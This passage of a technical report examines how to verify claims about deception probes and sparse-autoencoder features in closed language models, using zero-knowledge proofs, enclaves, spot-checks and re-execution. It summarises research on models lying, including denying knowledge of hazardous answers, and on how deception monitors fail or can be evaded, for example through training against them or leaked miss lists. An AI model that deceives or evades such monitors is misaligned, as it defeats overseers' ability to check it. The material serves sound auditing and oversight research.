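The correction divides the acceptable 5% by the number of candidates. Candidates tested on the same prompts tend to succeed and fail together, so the real chance of a lucky pass is lower than the figure in the middle column, but the corrected marks are safe either way. They aren't much higher than the original, so an honest developer loses little by declaring 100 candidates. A developer who hides them misleads the reader.

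Searching a dictionary makes chance matches much easier to find, especially with a small test. Suppose a test uses 50 deceptive and 50 honest prompts, and each of the 1,048,576 features fires on half of all prompts at random. A particular feature has about a one in 92,000 chance of firing on at least 35 of the deceptive prompts and at most 15 of the honest ones. About 11 features in the dictionary would therefore do so, and any of them could look like a deception feature. On 2,000 prompts, a feature unrelated to deception has essentially no chance of firing on 920 deceptive prompts and only 30 honest ones. Selection could still exaggerate a real effect, but it couldn't produce a result that strong by chance.

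Committing to a feature before seeing the fresh prompts removes most of the problem. The developer can search as widely as it likes on its own prompts, because the search doesn't use the fresh ones. If it then tests only the feature it committed to, the result needs no correction for multiple testing. Otherwise, the correction should count every candidate tested on fresh prompts, including those in failed audits. Only the auditor can supply these prompts, so the auditor can keep the count and publish it.

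In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) look for directions in a model's activations that separate lies from honest answers. They score each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compare these scores with those of 1,000 random directions on the same data. Their new direction scored higher than the published one it extends. That would have looked like progress on its own, but the gain was within the range they got by extending the published direction at random.

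Al Zami and colleagues also tried 16 layers, and they label two layers as chosen after seeing the results. A meaningless direction exceeds the upper edge of their random range 2.5% of the time, so it would have a 33% chance of doing so at least once across 16 independent layers. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers are similar. They state that they did not correct their layer-by-layer checks for multiple comparisons, so readers can discount those checks.

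Choices made while building a probe matter too. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instruction prompt for training a deception probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. A single universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. They argue that developers could get much of the larger gain honestly if they knew the type of deception in advance. In an audit, the developer would have to name the probe and the type before seeing the prompts.

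### Would another dictionary contain the same feature?

Sparse autoencoder training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers give different dictionaries of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

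In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features reappear when training is repeated. They trained 96 top-k dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2 activations, changing only the starting numbers. They counted two features as the same if their decoder columns, scaled to length 1, had a dot product of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

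The share of unstable features depended on the type of dictionary. In a ReLU dictionary, fewer than 1% of the features were unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. JumpReLU dictionaries had 3% to 5% unstable features and roughly matched top-k on reconstruction.

A developer can exploit this variation. Suppose a convincing deception feature appears in only 5% of training runs. A developer who trains 20 dictionaries has a 64% chance of getting it at least once, and can commit to a dictionary that has it. The running claim would be true of that dictionary and would hold on fresh prompts, because feature j separates the prompts. But readers would be wrong to conclude that "deception" is a natural part of the model's computation.

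Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, cover much the same region of the activations in every run, so they aren't pure noise, but each run divides that region up differently. Individually, unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and they responded to surface details of the text more often than stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones.

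An accurate label doesn't show that a feature is meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, a model that has learned nothing. Few of the features reappeared between runs, but they could score highly on an automatic test of whether their descriptions predict when they fire. A proof that a feature passes the label test described earlier could therefore be valid even if the feature means nothing.

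A developer could include in the claim that feature j is stable across training runs. It would train 20 dictionaries from starting numbers that the auditor supplies, commit to all of them, and prove that at least 19 contain a match for feature j. Showing a match takes one dot product of 5,120 numbers, with no forward pass. It is harder to prove that the developer trained the dictionaries from those starting numbers and didn't just copy column j into each of them. This would take a proof of training, or an auditor who watches the training. Alternatively, the developer could build the dictionary from features that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues did this and lost almost no reconstruction quality after brief further training.

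### Do probes work on new kinds of deception?

Fresh prompts from the same source show whether a result holds for that source. Deception in actual use may look different, and probes have a poor record of generalizing. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), probes on Google's Gemma 3 models scored above 0.96 AUROC on clean benchmarks but failed when the text changed. Training on examples in varied styles restored the score to about 0.98 on unseen styles. The weakness in that case came from narrow training data, which the developer could fix.

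Al Zami and colleagues give a harder case using Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question although tests show they know it. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked these lies well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which is set so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary answers. The running claim also uses a fixed threshold, τ. A developer could therefore prove a good result with a τ that suits the audit prompts, even if the feature stays below τ on another kind of lie.

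The wording of the replies explains part of these results. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in that dataset were denials of knowledge, so a detector that only checked whether a reply denied knowledge would score 0.916 without using the activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Directions built from role-played deception did no better than random ones at this comparison on Llama. A direction built to detect whether the model knows the answer did better, separating the lies from the honest answers on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

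von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests that separate truth from things that usually accompany it. One test sets a sum such as 7 + 6 and asks for the answer in square brackets, then compares the correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. A probe that really tracks obedience to instructions gets this backwards. Another test makes the false answer the more likely one, and a third gives the model a character who privately believes something false. All eight published probes that they evaluated failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts along with answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three.

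The main dataset of von Klinski and colleagues contains true answers that a model gave as an ordinary assistant and false ones that it gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. Because the instructions to the model reveal which answers are false, a probe could score perfectly by recognising the character. To prevent this, they also put true and false answers after the same character's instructions, and many of the older probes failed on that version. An auditor who used only the first version could receive a valid proof of an excellent score from a probe that detects role-play.

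Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor's readings uninformative, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites experiments in which this happened.

An auditor can add tests like these to the fresh prompts. In the worked example, three more sets of 2,000 prompts would add $39 to $96 in computing costs. The developer would have to commit to feature j and τ before learning which tests the auditor picked, then prove a separate count for each. A feature that passes could still be following another pattern that the tests don't cover.

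## What must be trusted in the proof system, and what can leak?

The tests in the previous section guard against true counts that mislead, but not against false counts. A reader who accepts 920 and 30 because a proof verified relies on mathematical assumptions, a list of equations that somebody wrote, and a program that checks them. If any of these fails, a developer may be able to prove a false count with a file that looks normal. A flawed or overused proof system could also reveal the developer's weights.

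### Hard problems and secret parameters

A commitment is binding only if some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. The elliptic-curve commitments in the worked example publish a count m as m × g + ρ × h. If the developer knew that h equals 7 × g, a true count of 93 false alarms with ρ = 1 would give 100 × g, and a count of 30 with ρ = 10 would give the same point. The developer could then commit to 93 and prove a bound on 30. On a real curve no ordinary computer could find the ratio between h and g, but whoever picked h might have chosen it as a known multiple of g. Designers therefore derive the points by hashing a public phrase. A large quantum computer could still find the ratio and forge new proofs, although a proof published before such a machine existed would still be good evidence.

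Some systems with very short proofs need a *trusted setup*, in which somebody picks a secret number, calculates public parameters from it, and deletes it. Anyone who keeps the number can forge a proof of any statement. If the developer ran the setup alone, a verified proof would be no more trustworthy than the developer's word. The usual remedy is a ceremony in which many people each contribute a secret, and the result is safe if at least one deletes theirs. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) lists security against quantum computers and a setup without secrets among five properties that matter for checking AI systems. FlashProve and Sable build their commitments from hash functions and error-correcting codes, which need no trusted setup.

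The codes also need an assumption. The verifier opens random positions in a coded list to check that the list is close to a valid one. Under the strictest analysis of the faster prover in Song's design, each opening misses a bad list with probability 9/16. The chance that 72 openings all miss is about 2⁻⁶⁰, which an attacker with 2⁶⁰ attempts could hope to beat. With 128 openings, the chance falls to about 2⁻¹⁰⁶. Some of Song's tests used 72 or 100 openings and relied on a stronger analysis that Song calls provisional. An auditor should insist on 128 openings, since the increase hardly changed the proving time. Even then, Song lists part of the folding step's security as an assumption.

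### Fiat–Shamir with a real hash function

Fiat–Shamir replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes. Security proofs for it usually treat the hash as a perfectly random function, as Scaramuzza and colleagues note, but a real hash is a short public program. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) exploits this difference to attack a standard proof system based on sumcheck. Earlier attacks of this kind had worked only on protocols designed to fail.

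The attack puts a copy of the hash function inside the calculation that the proof covers. The calculation can then work out the verifier's challenge, which a prover is not supposed to know in advance, and adjust its numbers to pass the check at exactly that point. The same work showed that, for any calculation and any chosen output, an attacker can build a second calculation that gives the same results as the original on every input, and can produce an accepted proof that this second calculation gave the chosen output.

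An auditor who ran the rigged calculation on thousands of inputs would find nothing wrong, so someone has to read how the calculation is built. For a closed architecture, the developer may have written the calculation.

Designers have mostly responded by making sure the calculation cannot compute the hash. They can publish the calculation in advance and check that it contains no copy of the hash, or pick a hash that takes more steps than the calculation can perform. But some designs need to compute a hash inside the proof. Solberg's planned second proof would cover the checker's work, much of which is hashing. Song's design computes a hash inside the proof to open hidden weights, and Song acknowledges relying on a heuristic there. No attack on either design seems to have appeared.

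A live conversation avoids the problem, because the auditor generates the random numbers only after the developer has committed. But only that auditor has reason to believe the result. A dishonest auditor could have told the developer the numbers beforehand, so the public would again have to trust an auditor.

### Do the equations match the claim?

Cryptographers call the list of equations that a proof checks a *circuit*, which is unrelated to the circuits of interpretability research. If an equation is missing, a false claim can pass the check. In the toy example, feature j has values −1 and 5 at the two tokens, with τ = 3. The proof needs lookups to show that the developer reported the highest value. If the programmer forgets them, the developer can report −1 instead of 5, and the prompt is counted as one on which the feature doesn't fire.

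Honest proofs verify with or without the missing lookups, so testers have to try to cheat to reveal the gap. Song ran one honest case and 13 attacks, including altered weights, skipped layers, a shortened context and a changed hidden prompt, and the verifier rejected all 13. Such tests cover only attacks that someone thought of. Solberg proves that each building block of Sable's circuit accepts exactly one output for given inputs. The steps that an interpretability claim adds would need the same kind of proof.

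The circuit can also have no missing constraints and still compute something other than what readers think. For example, suppose feature j has the values shown on two invented four-token prompts, with τ still 3.

| Firing rule | Deceptive prompt (0, 1, 2, 6) | Honest prompt (0, 5, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The highest value at any token exceeds τ | Fires | Fires |
| The value at the last token exceeds τ | Fires | Doesn't fire |
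| The average value exceeds τ | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| The highest value exceeds τ, but a bug skips the last token | Doesn't fire | Fires |

The sentence "feature j fires on deceptive prompts and rarely on honest ones" fits all four rules. On this pair, the feature looks perfect under the last-token rule and completely wrong under the off-by-one bug.

Other small choices matter as much. Many deceptive test prompts contain an instruction to lie, so a rule that looks at every token may detect the instruction, while a rule that looks only at the model's reply is closer to what most readers would imagine. "Layer 43" could mean the activations that enter the layer or those that leave it, and a programmer who counts layers from 0 would pick a different layer from one who counts from 1. If an encoder trained on one set of activations were applied to another, the proof would still be valid,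 but the encoder's output would be meaningless.

The best check is probably to run the circuit on an open model with a public sparse autoencoder, then compare its counts with those from independently written ordinary code. This would catch a circuit that reads the wrong layer or skips a token. It wouldn't catch a missing equation or a hidden copy of the hash, so a specialist has to read the circuit as well. Readers also need to check that their verifier uses the circuit the specialist read, which they can do if the developer publishes the source and anyone can rebuild the circuit from it.

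### What the machine-checked proofs cover

FlashProve's team used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The release includes two verifiers, according to Help Net Security. The team has proved that one, written in Lean, accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. It is slow, so the team also wrote a fast verifier in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will.

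An auditor can reduce this risk by running the Lean verifier on the proofs that matter. The larger problem is that FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and the team doesn't promise that the three match. A person has to read the Lean statements to check, and the release includes a visualizer to help.

Reading is necessary because a computer checks the proof, not whether the definitions mean what their names suggest. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, demonstrates this with seven tiny Lean files that all build. Five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in another, 1 counts as a prime number. Three of the tricks pass every automated check, and only someone who reads the definitions will notice them. A Lean theorem about the running claim could likewise define "fires" with the last-token rule and still be correct.

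Solberg notes that FlashProve's prover, written in C++ and GPU code, has been tested but not formally proved correct. A correct verifier rejects a false statement whatever program made the proof, so this gap matters less to the reader than to the developer, whose weights are hidden by random masks that the prover generates. Suppose a bug made the prover reuse a mask of 4 for the secret value 17 in two proofs, with public multipliers 2 and 5. The proofs would contain 17 + 2 × 4 = 25 and 17 + 5 × 4 = 37. Dividing the difference between the results, 12, by the difference between the multipliers, 3, gives the mask, and subtracting 2 × 4 from 25 gives the secret.

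Song adds that FlashProve's Lean proofs cover the security of single requests but not yet zero knowledge for batches, which the published speeds depend on.

FlashProve-Next has 696 Lean declarations in 28 modules, with no gaps marked "to be proved later". They cover how the random sampling limits cheating, the sumcheck and lookup steps, and the byte-level programs that check most of Song's types of proof. Song lists what remains unchecked, which includes

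- the link between the program that builds the circuit and the abstract equations that the theorems describe;
- the test that a committed list is close to a valid code word;
- zero knowledge for the whole of the faster prover;
- the rounding rules for real chips, which rest on measurements.

The type of proof in Song's test on a model with 30 billion weights is also not among those formalized in Lean.

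Much of this work now involves AI. According to Infobae, Anthropic says it included statements that people can audit because Claude helped optimize FlashProve. Rahul Dalal, whom Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) names as one of FlashProve's creators, ran a related experiment at the company Succinct. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, he describes using Claude to put the main theorems of VEIL into Lean. VEIL adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems, and its security depended on thirty pages of arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but not a substitute for peer review.

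It now looks feasible to prove that a verifier's compiled code matches its protocol. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that a DeepMind team and its AI agents proved that the Signal messaging app's compiled encryption code matches its specification. The proof took about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematics and 5.3 million to connect it to the machine instructions. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to review. A similar proof for FlashProve's C++ verifier could remove the need to trust that its code is correct. People would still have to read the specification, and neither FlashProve's theorems nor Song's cover the encoder, the maximum, the threshold or the count in the running claim.

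### What the publication reveals

A proof hides the witness but not the statement. For example, a statement about a deception feature in layer 43 reveals part of the model's design and where the developer found the feature, which a competitor might find useful.

Song aims to hide the model's attention type, number formats and size, publishing only upper limits on the size. The current version still fixes the coarse shape of the model and leaves hiding the provider's choice of architecture for later. In an interpretability audit, however, the less a developer reveals about the circuit, the harder it is for a specialist to confirm that the circuit reads the right activations.

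The answer leaks information too. Publishing a yes or no for each prompt would reveal 2,000 bits, which is negligible compared with the model's weights but not with a probe. A probe with 5,120 weights of 8 bits each holds 40,960 bits, so about 20 such audits could in principle contain as much information as the whole probe, though an outsider would struggle to extract it without the activations. A more practical danger is that the list of deceptive prompts on which feature j didn't fire would help people evade a monitor that uses the feature. Publishing only whether the two bounds hold avoids this.

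The time it takes to produce a proof can also leak information about the weights. Infobae reports that Anthropic warns of this and left it out of the scope of the first FlashProve release. An auditor can deal with it by agreeing on a publication date, since nobody needs an audit's result within seconds.

### Commitments that wear out

An audit of 2,000 prompts takes 84 FlashProve batches, so one commitment, which is limited to 688,127 batches, could cover about 8,000 audits. The limit matters far more when the same commitment also serves customers, because their proofs count toward it too. A provider that makes proofs on several servers would need to keep one count across all of them.

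Sable's proofs have no hiding property, so each one can leak information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that roughly 19,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights. At 125 proofs per audit, that is about 150 audits, or around 12 years of monthly audits. The estimate assumes an outsider who solves for the weights by ordinary algebra. The true limit could be lower, because each opened number holds about 31 bits while a weight has only 8. In principle, about a quarter as many numbers could determine the weights, though recovering them from so few would probably take an infeasible search.

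### When the developer doesn't produce a proof

Repeated requests for proofs of a bound can reveal the exact count. If an auditor asks a developer to prove that feature j fires on at most 30 of the 1,000 honest prompts and the developer declines, the auditor will suspect that the true count is above 30. If the auditor can keep asking with other limits, each answer or refusal can halve the range of possible counts, so ten questions are enough to find the exact one.

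Song's argument concerns proofs of ordinary replies. If a provider can't prove a reply because its floating-point run differs from the integer surrogate, the failure depends on secret activations. Suppose a prompt never causes a failure with one set of weights but causes one in 1,000 attempts with another. If the provider uses the second set, someone who sends the prompt 3,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which would distinguish it from the first. Song shows that any nonzero failure rate from such mismatches eventually lets an outsider do this.

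According to Ticong, none of 192 stored replies from an ordinary floating-point engine matched the top choices of FlashProve's integer model at every position. If the rule required an exact match, a dishonest provider could therefore blame a missing proof on rounding. To prevent this, Song sets the rounding allowances so that an honest provider fails at most about once in a million replies. Song also has the provider publish its rules for refusing requests and a log of outages, so that a missing proof can be explained publicly without relying on secrets.

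An interpretability audit can avoid rounding failures because the developer runs the surrogate afresh on the auditor's prompts. But the developer can still choose not to prove an unwelcome result. The auditor can address this beforehand by changing the statement so that the developer proves whether both bounds hold, rather than that they hold, and the published result is "yes" or "no". The developer can then always produce a proof, so there is no innocent mathematical explanation for a missing one. To stop the auditor from searching for the exact count, the two sides would also fix the bounds and the number of questions before the auditor sends the prompts.

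## Do secure hardware and cheaper checks do the job better?

A zero-knowledge proof of the running claim costs $13 to $32 in computing, but the developer must first replace the model with a whole-number version and write a circuit for its architecture. An auditor could instead use the ordinary model and accept a signature from secure hardware, check random pieces of the calculation, or run the model again. These alternatives all take less computing than a proof but require the reader to trust more.

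### How hardware can vouch for a calculation

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. The processor encrypts the region's memory and can sign a statement about the software running inside. Checking that statement from another computer is called *remote attestation*. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for secret test prompts. For this report's example claim, it would work as follows.

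1. The chip maker burns a secret into each processor, which derives a signing key from it. The chip maker publishes a certificate for that key.
2. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that loads the weights, the dictionary and the prompts, runs the model to layer 43, and outputs the two counts. Each of them builds the software from source and notes its hash.
3. The machine starts the enclave. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, so the hashes cover everything from the firmware to the program.
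4. The enclave generates a new pair of encryption keys. The processor signs a report that contains the hashes, the public key, and a random number that the auditor has just sent. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report.
5. The developer and the auditor check the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compare the hashes with their own. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights with the enclave's public key, and the auditor does the same with the prompts.
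6. The program runs and outputs the counts, with a signed report that ties them to hashes of the weights, the dictionary and the prompts. The enclave then shuts down and the memory key disappears.

When an auditor uses an enclave, the developer never sees the prompts. A zero-knowledge proof can't keep them hidden from the developer, because the prover needs them to run the model. The auditor could therefore reuse the same 2,000 prompts on the next version of the model if the test runs in an enclave. The program in the enclave is also ordinary code, so it can run the floating-point model that customers use, whatever its architecture.

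Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is correct. A program with an off-by-one error that skips the last token would still get a valid signature. Attackers can also exploit anything the hashes leave out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities in Meta's system for processing private messages inside enclaves. They could have compromised the privacy the system was meant to provide, but Meta patched them before launch.

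A developer may also refuse to show its inference code to the auditor. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, while the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection.

### What the trials have tested

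*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. The transfer and calculation took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

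Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran safety benchmarks on a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. To show that customers get the audited model, the audit enclave publishes its signed result in a public log, and the enclave that later serves customers starts only if the hash of its weights matches the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

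Amazon's enclaves, which they used, have no GPU, so the model managed 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a GPU without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues give the extra cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor. By their own prices, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, the enclave costs about 48 times as much. At $5.80, the 2,048,000 tokens of the worked audit would cost $119 and take 13 days, which is worse than a zero-knowledge proof for a model four times the size. (Reading a prompt is usually faster than writing a reply, so the real figure is probably lower.)

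GPUs with built-in enclaves change the comparison because they add little delay: Allen and colleagues report a slowdown below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. But these figures are for ordinary use, in which nobody looks at the activations.

The trial closest to the running claim did look at them. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, in enclaves on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. It attached an interpretability library from the UK AI Security Institute, which copies out the activations as each layer runs. Turning on the enclave's encryption slowed the model by 33% to 38%. (McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sold the enclave service.)

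Most of that penalty comes from how the library works. A serving program normally records the GPU's instructions for one token and replays them for the next, so the main processor has little to do. The library's copying code doesn't run during a replay, so the library turns replay off. The main processor then sends hundreds of separate instructions per token, and the enclave encrypts each one. In one test, a run took 0.445 seconds with replay and no encryption, 1.567 seconds with the library (3.5 times as long), and 2.168 seconds with the library and encryption (4.9 times as long).

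In the worked audit, reading the 2,000 prompts would take about four minutes at the speed of the standard serving program in Solberg's tests. Even if the library and the encryption made this five times slower, the GPU time would still cost less than a dollar.

Pour Demain used public weights, so an enclave failure would not have exposed any secrets. Google DeepMind took the risk of exposing secret weights in August 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside groups had tested the model without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their prompts. AVERI, an institute for AI verification, used prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The testers collected only the model's replies, not its activations. Trask and colleagues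 cite an overhead of under 5%, a figure Nvidia published in 2023, not one measured in the trial.

They also admit three gaps. Some of the code that runs Gemini is proprietary, and they judged it too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because building it requires private signing keys. And Google's service signed and checked the attestation reports. AVERI may have good reason to trust Google with its prompts, but because Google supplied the model, the cloud and the checking service, a member of the public who doubted Google's word would learn little from this attestation.

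No trial with both a closed model and its activations has appeared yet. One obstacle is that activations can help an outsider reconstruct the weights, so the enclave must limit what leaves it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators analytical results but not the raw weights, with a controlled exit that limits how much they could extract. Checking the running claim would release very little information, because only two counts have to leave the enclave.

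### What physical attacks do to the guarantee

Allen and colleagues note that enclaves mainly defend against hostile software. A person who can open the machine is harder to stop. Since 2025, security researchers have published attacks in which a device placed between the processor and its memory reads or alters the encrypted traffic. Some recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD have replied that their enclaves aren't designed to resist such physical attacks, so customers shouldn't expect a software patch to solve the problem. In mid-2025, Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to keep physical attackers out, which now looks too optimistic.

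A developer with a stolen key could sign a report for counts that no enclave calculated. A cloud provider that can extract a key from its own machines could cheat without the chip maker's help, contrary to Trask and colleagues' argument that the two would have to collude.

The location of the machine therefore matters. If the developer hosts the enclave in its own data centre, the party with the most to gain from a forged count has unlimited time alone with the hardware. A cloud company with no stake in the result is a better host, but anyone relying on the result must still trust its staff and locks. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a design for protecting Claude's weights and users' data, relies on the company's cloud providers for physical security, partly because some AI chips don't support enclaves yet.

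A leaked key also casts doubt on old results, because anyone who has it can sign a report and backdate it. A reader can rule this out only if a public log recorded the genuine report before the leak. Hash-based proofs such as FlashProve's use no signing key that could leak.

If an auditor runs the same audit on hardware from two manufacturers, a forger would have to break both. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes secrecy worse, since breaking either enclave is enough to leak the weights.

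### Spot-checks on a committed trace

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues avoid special hardware in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* by using the random-path test described earlier. The checker follows a whole path because two similar models often differ noticeably only in their later layers, so checking one random activation would usually miss a swap between them.

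The comparison used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and a 64-token text, and zkLLM ran on the same GPU, an RTX 3090.

| | zkLLM | Spot-check of one path |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 388 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations |
| Time to check | 2.36 seconds | 12.4 milliseconds |
| Size | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |

The spot-check is roughly 67,000 times faster to produce, but it establishes much less. The security theorem covers a developer who runs some other model and honestly commits to that model's activations, but not one who invents activations.

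Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge activations. They assumed the attacker had the full weights and used an optimiser to search for activations that would match them, but none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. They note that stronger attacks may exist, and they leave protection against an arbitrary cheater on language models as an open problem.

The checker measures the gap between a claimed activation and the one that the committed weights produce from the claimed inputs. Their experiments instead report the gap between the true model's activation and the one that the true weights produce from the substitute's inputs. The two gaps should usually grow together, but setting a pass mark requires the first.

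For the running claim, the main weakness is that a developer can cheat by changing very little. In the toy example, the activation (3, 4) gives feature j a value of 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 − 5 = 5, above the threshold of 3. Suppose the prompt is honest and the developer doesn't want the feature to fire. It commits to (2, 4) instead, which gives a value of 3, not above the threshold. The check on the encoder row passes because it uses the claimed activation. The checker then continues the path through one of the two numbers and notices the fraud only if it picks the altered one.

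With 5,120 numbers, each path has a one in 5,120 chance of catching a single altered number. A checker would need about 15,000 paths at every suspicious token to catch it with 95% probability, which removes most of the method's advantage over a full proof.

Each opened path also reveals weights and activations, because the scheme isn't zero-knowledge. It therefore suits open models, or a checker who is allowed to see parts of the model.

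Spot-checks work better against cheating that must be widespread to be worthwhile. A provider who serves a cheaper model to save money will do it many times, so even a modest chance of detection on each reply adds up, and a large fine strengthens the deterrent. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same idea to the fine-tuning of proprietary models, which is useful because proofs of training are still slow. Spot-checks are less suited to catching a developer who wants to report 30 false alarms instead of 60, because that takes only 30 false results, once per model.

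### Running the model again

The simplest way to check a calculation is to repeat it, but rounding makes this harder, as it does for proofs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times through the same serving program, produced 80 different outputs, even though the program always chose the most likely token. The checker therefore has to tell harmless rounding from a real change.

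In the main method, Token-DiFR, the provider and the checker use the same random seed. Models usually choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. With a shared seed the noise is identical, so only differences in the scores can change the choice. The checker runs the finished reply through its own copy of the model and compares the total for each token in the reply with the highest total at that position. Rounding is a good explanation if the checker's top token totals 7.2 and the provider's token totals 7.1, but not if the provider's token totals 4. Averaged over 300 tokens, these gaps separated a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

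Other methods compare activations. In TOPLOC, an earlier system, the provider sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantization because it uses one pass threshold for all models. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations into a fingerprint with a random projection, which measures them along random directions. For example, the activation (3, 4) measured along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the checker's copy gives 4.6, the activations differ. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization, and the fingerprints took up 25% to 75% less data than those of earlier methods.

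All of these methods require the checker to have the weights, because the only way to tell whether the number 5 is correct is to run the model on the same text. A vetted third party can do this, but the public can do it only if the weights are open.

A checker who has the weights doesn't need fingerprints for the running claim. It can run the 2,000 prompts, apply the encoder row and count the prompts that cross the threshold. It can also try things the developer didn't offer to prove, such as moving the threshold or inserting suspicious words into honest prompts. Small rounding differences may push a few prompts across the threshold, so its count may differ slightly from 30.

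Fingerprints help link the audit to the service. In the earlier example, a provider secretly adds a steering vector at layer 43, which the looser of FlashProve-Next's sampling modes could miss. The vector changes the activations in later layers, so a fingerprint of the final layer would probably reveal it, although Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this case. They also explain that a fingerprint shows only that the model could have produced those activations from that text. A provider could write a reply by hand, run it through the real model and send correct fingerprints. Token-DiFR catches this because handwritten tokens wouldn't match the shared seed.

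### The methods compared

The table applies each method to the running claim. The costs are for GPU time only, for a model with about 32 billion weights.

| Method | Whom or what the reader trusts | Cost | Are the weights hidden? | Can anyone check later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, the circuit and the verifier program | $13 to $32, before the cost of hiding the weights | Yes, with a system like FlashProve | Yes |
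| Enclave on a GPU | The chip makers, whoever can open the machine, and the program | Under $1 | Yes, unless the enclave breaks | Anyone can check the signature, but not the calculation |
| Spot-check of committed activations | The developer not to forge activations | Under $1 | No, each check reveals some | Yes, if the random paths came from a public source |
| Re-running the model | The checker | Under $1 | Only from people other than the checker | Only someone else with the weights |

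The savings of at most $31 per audit shouldn't determine the choice. The other columns matter more, and the best method depends on who is asking.

A regulator with security clearance should run the model itself, on the developer's machines or on secure ones of its own, because it can then investigate anything that looks odd and learn more than it would from any proof. Its own copy of the weights would be another target for thieves, so a regulator without strong security should prefer the developer's machines or an enclave. An enclave would also keep the regulator's prompts secret. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. A proof becomes useful when the regulator has to convince someone else, such as a foreign government.

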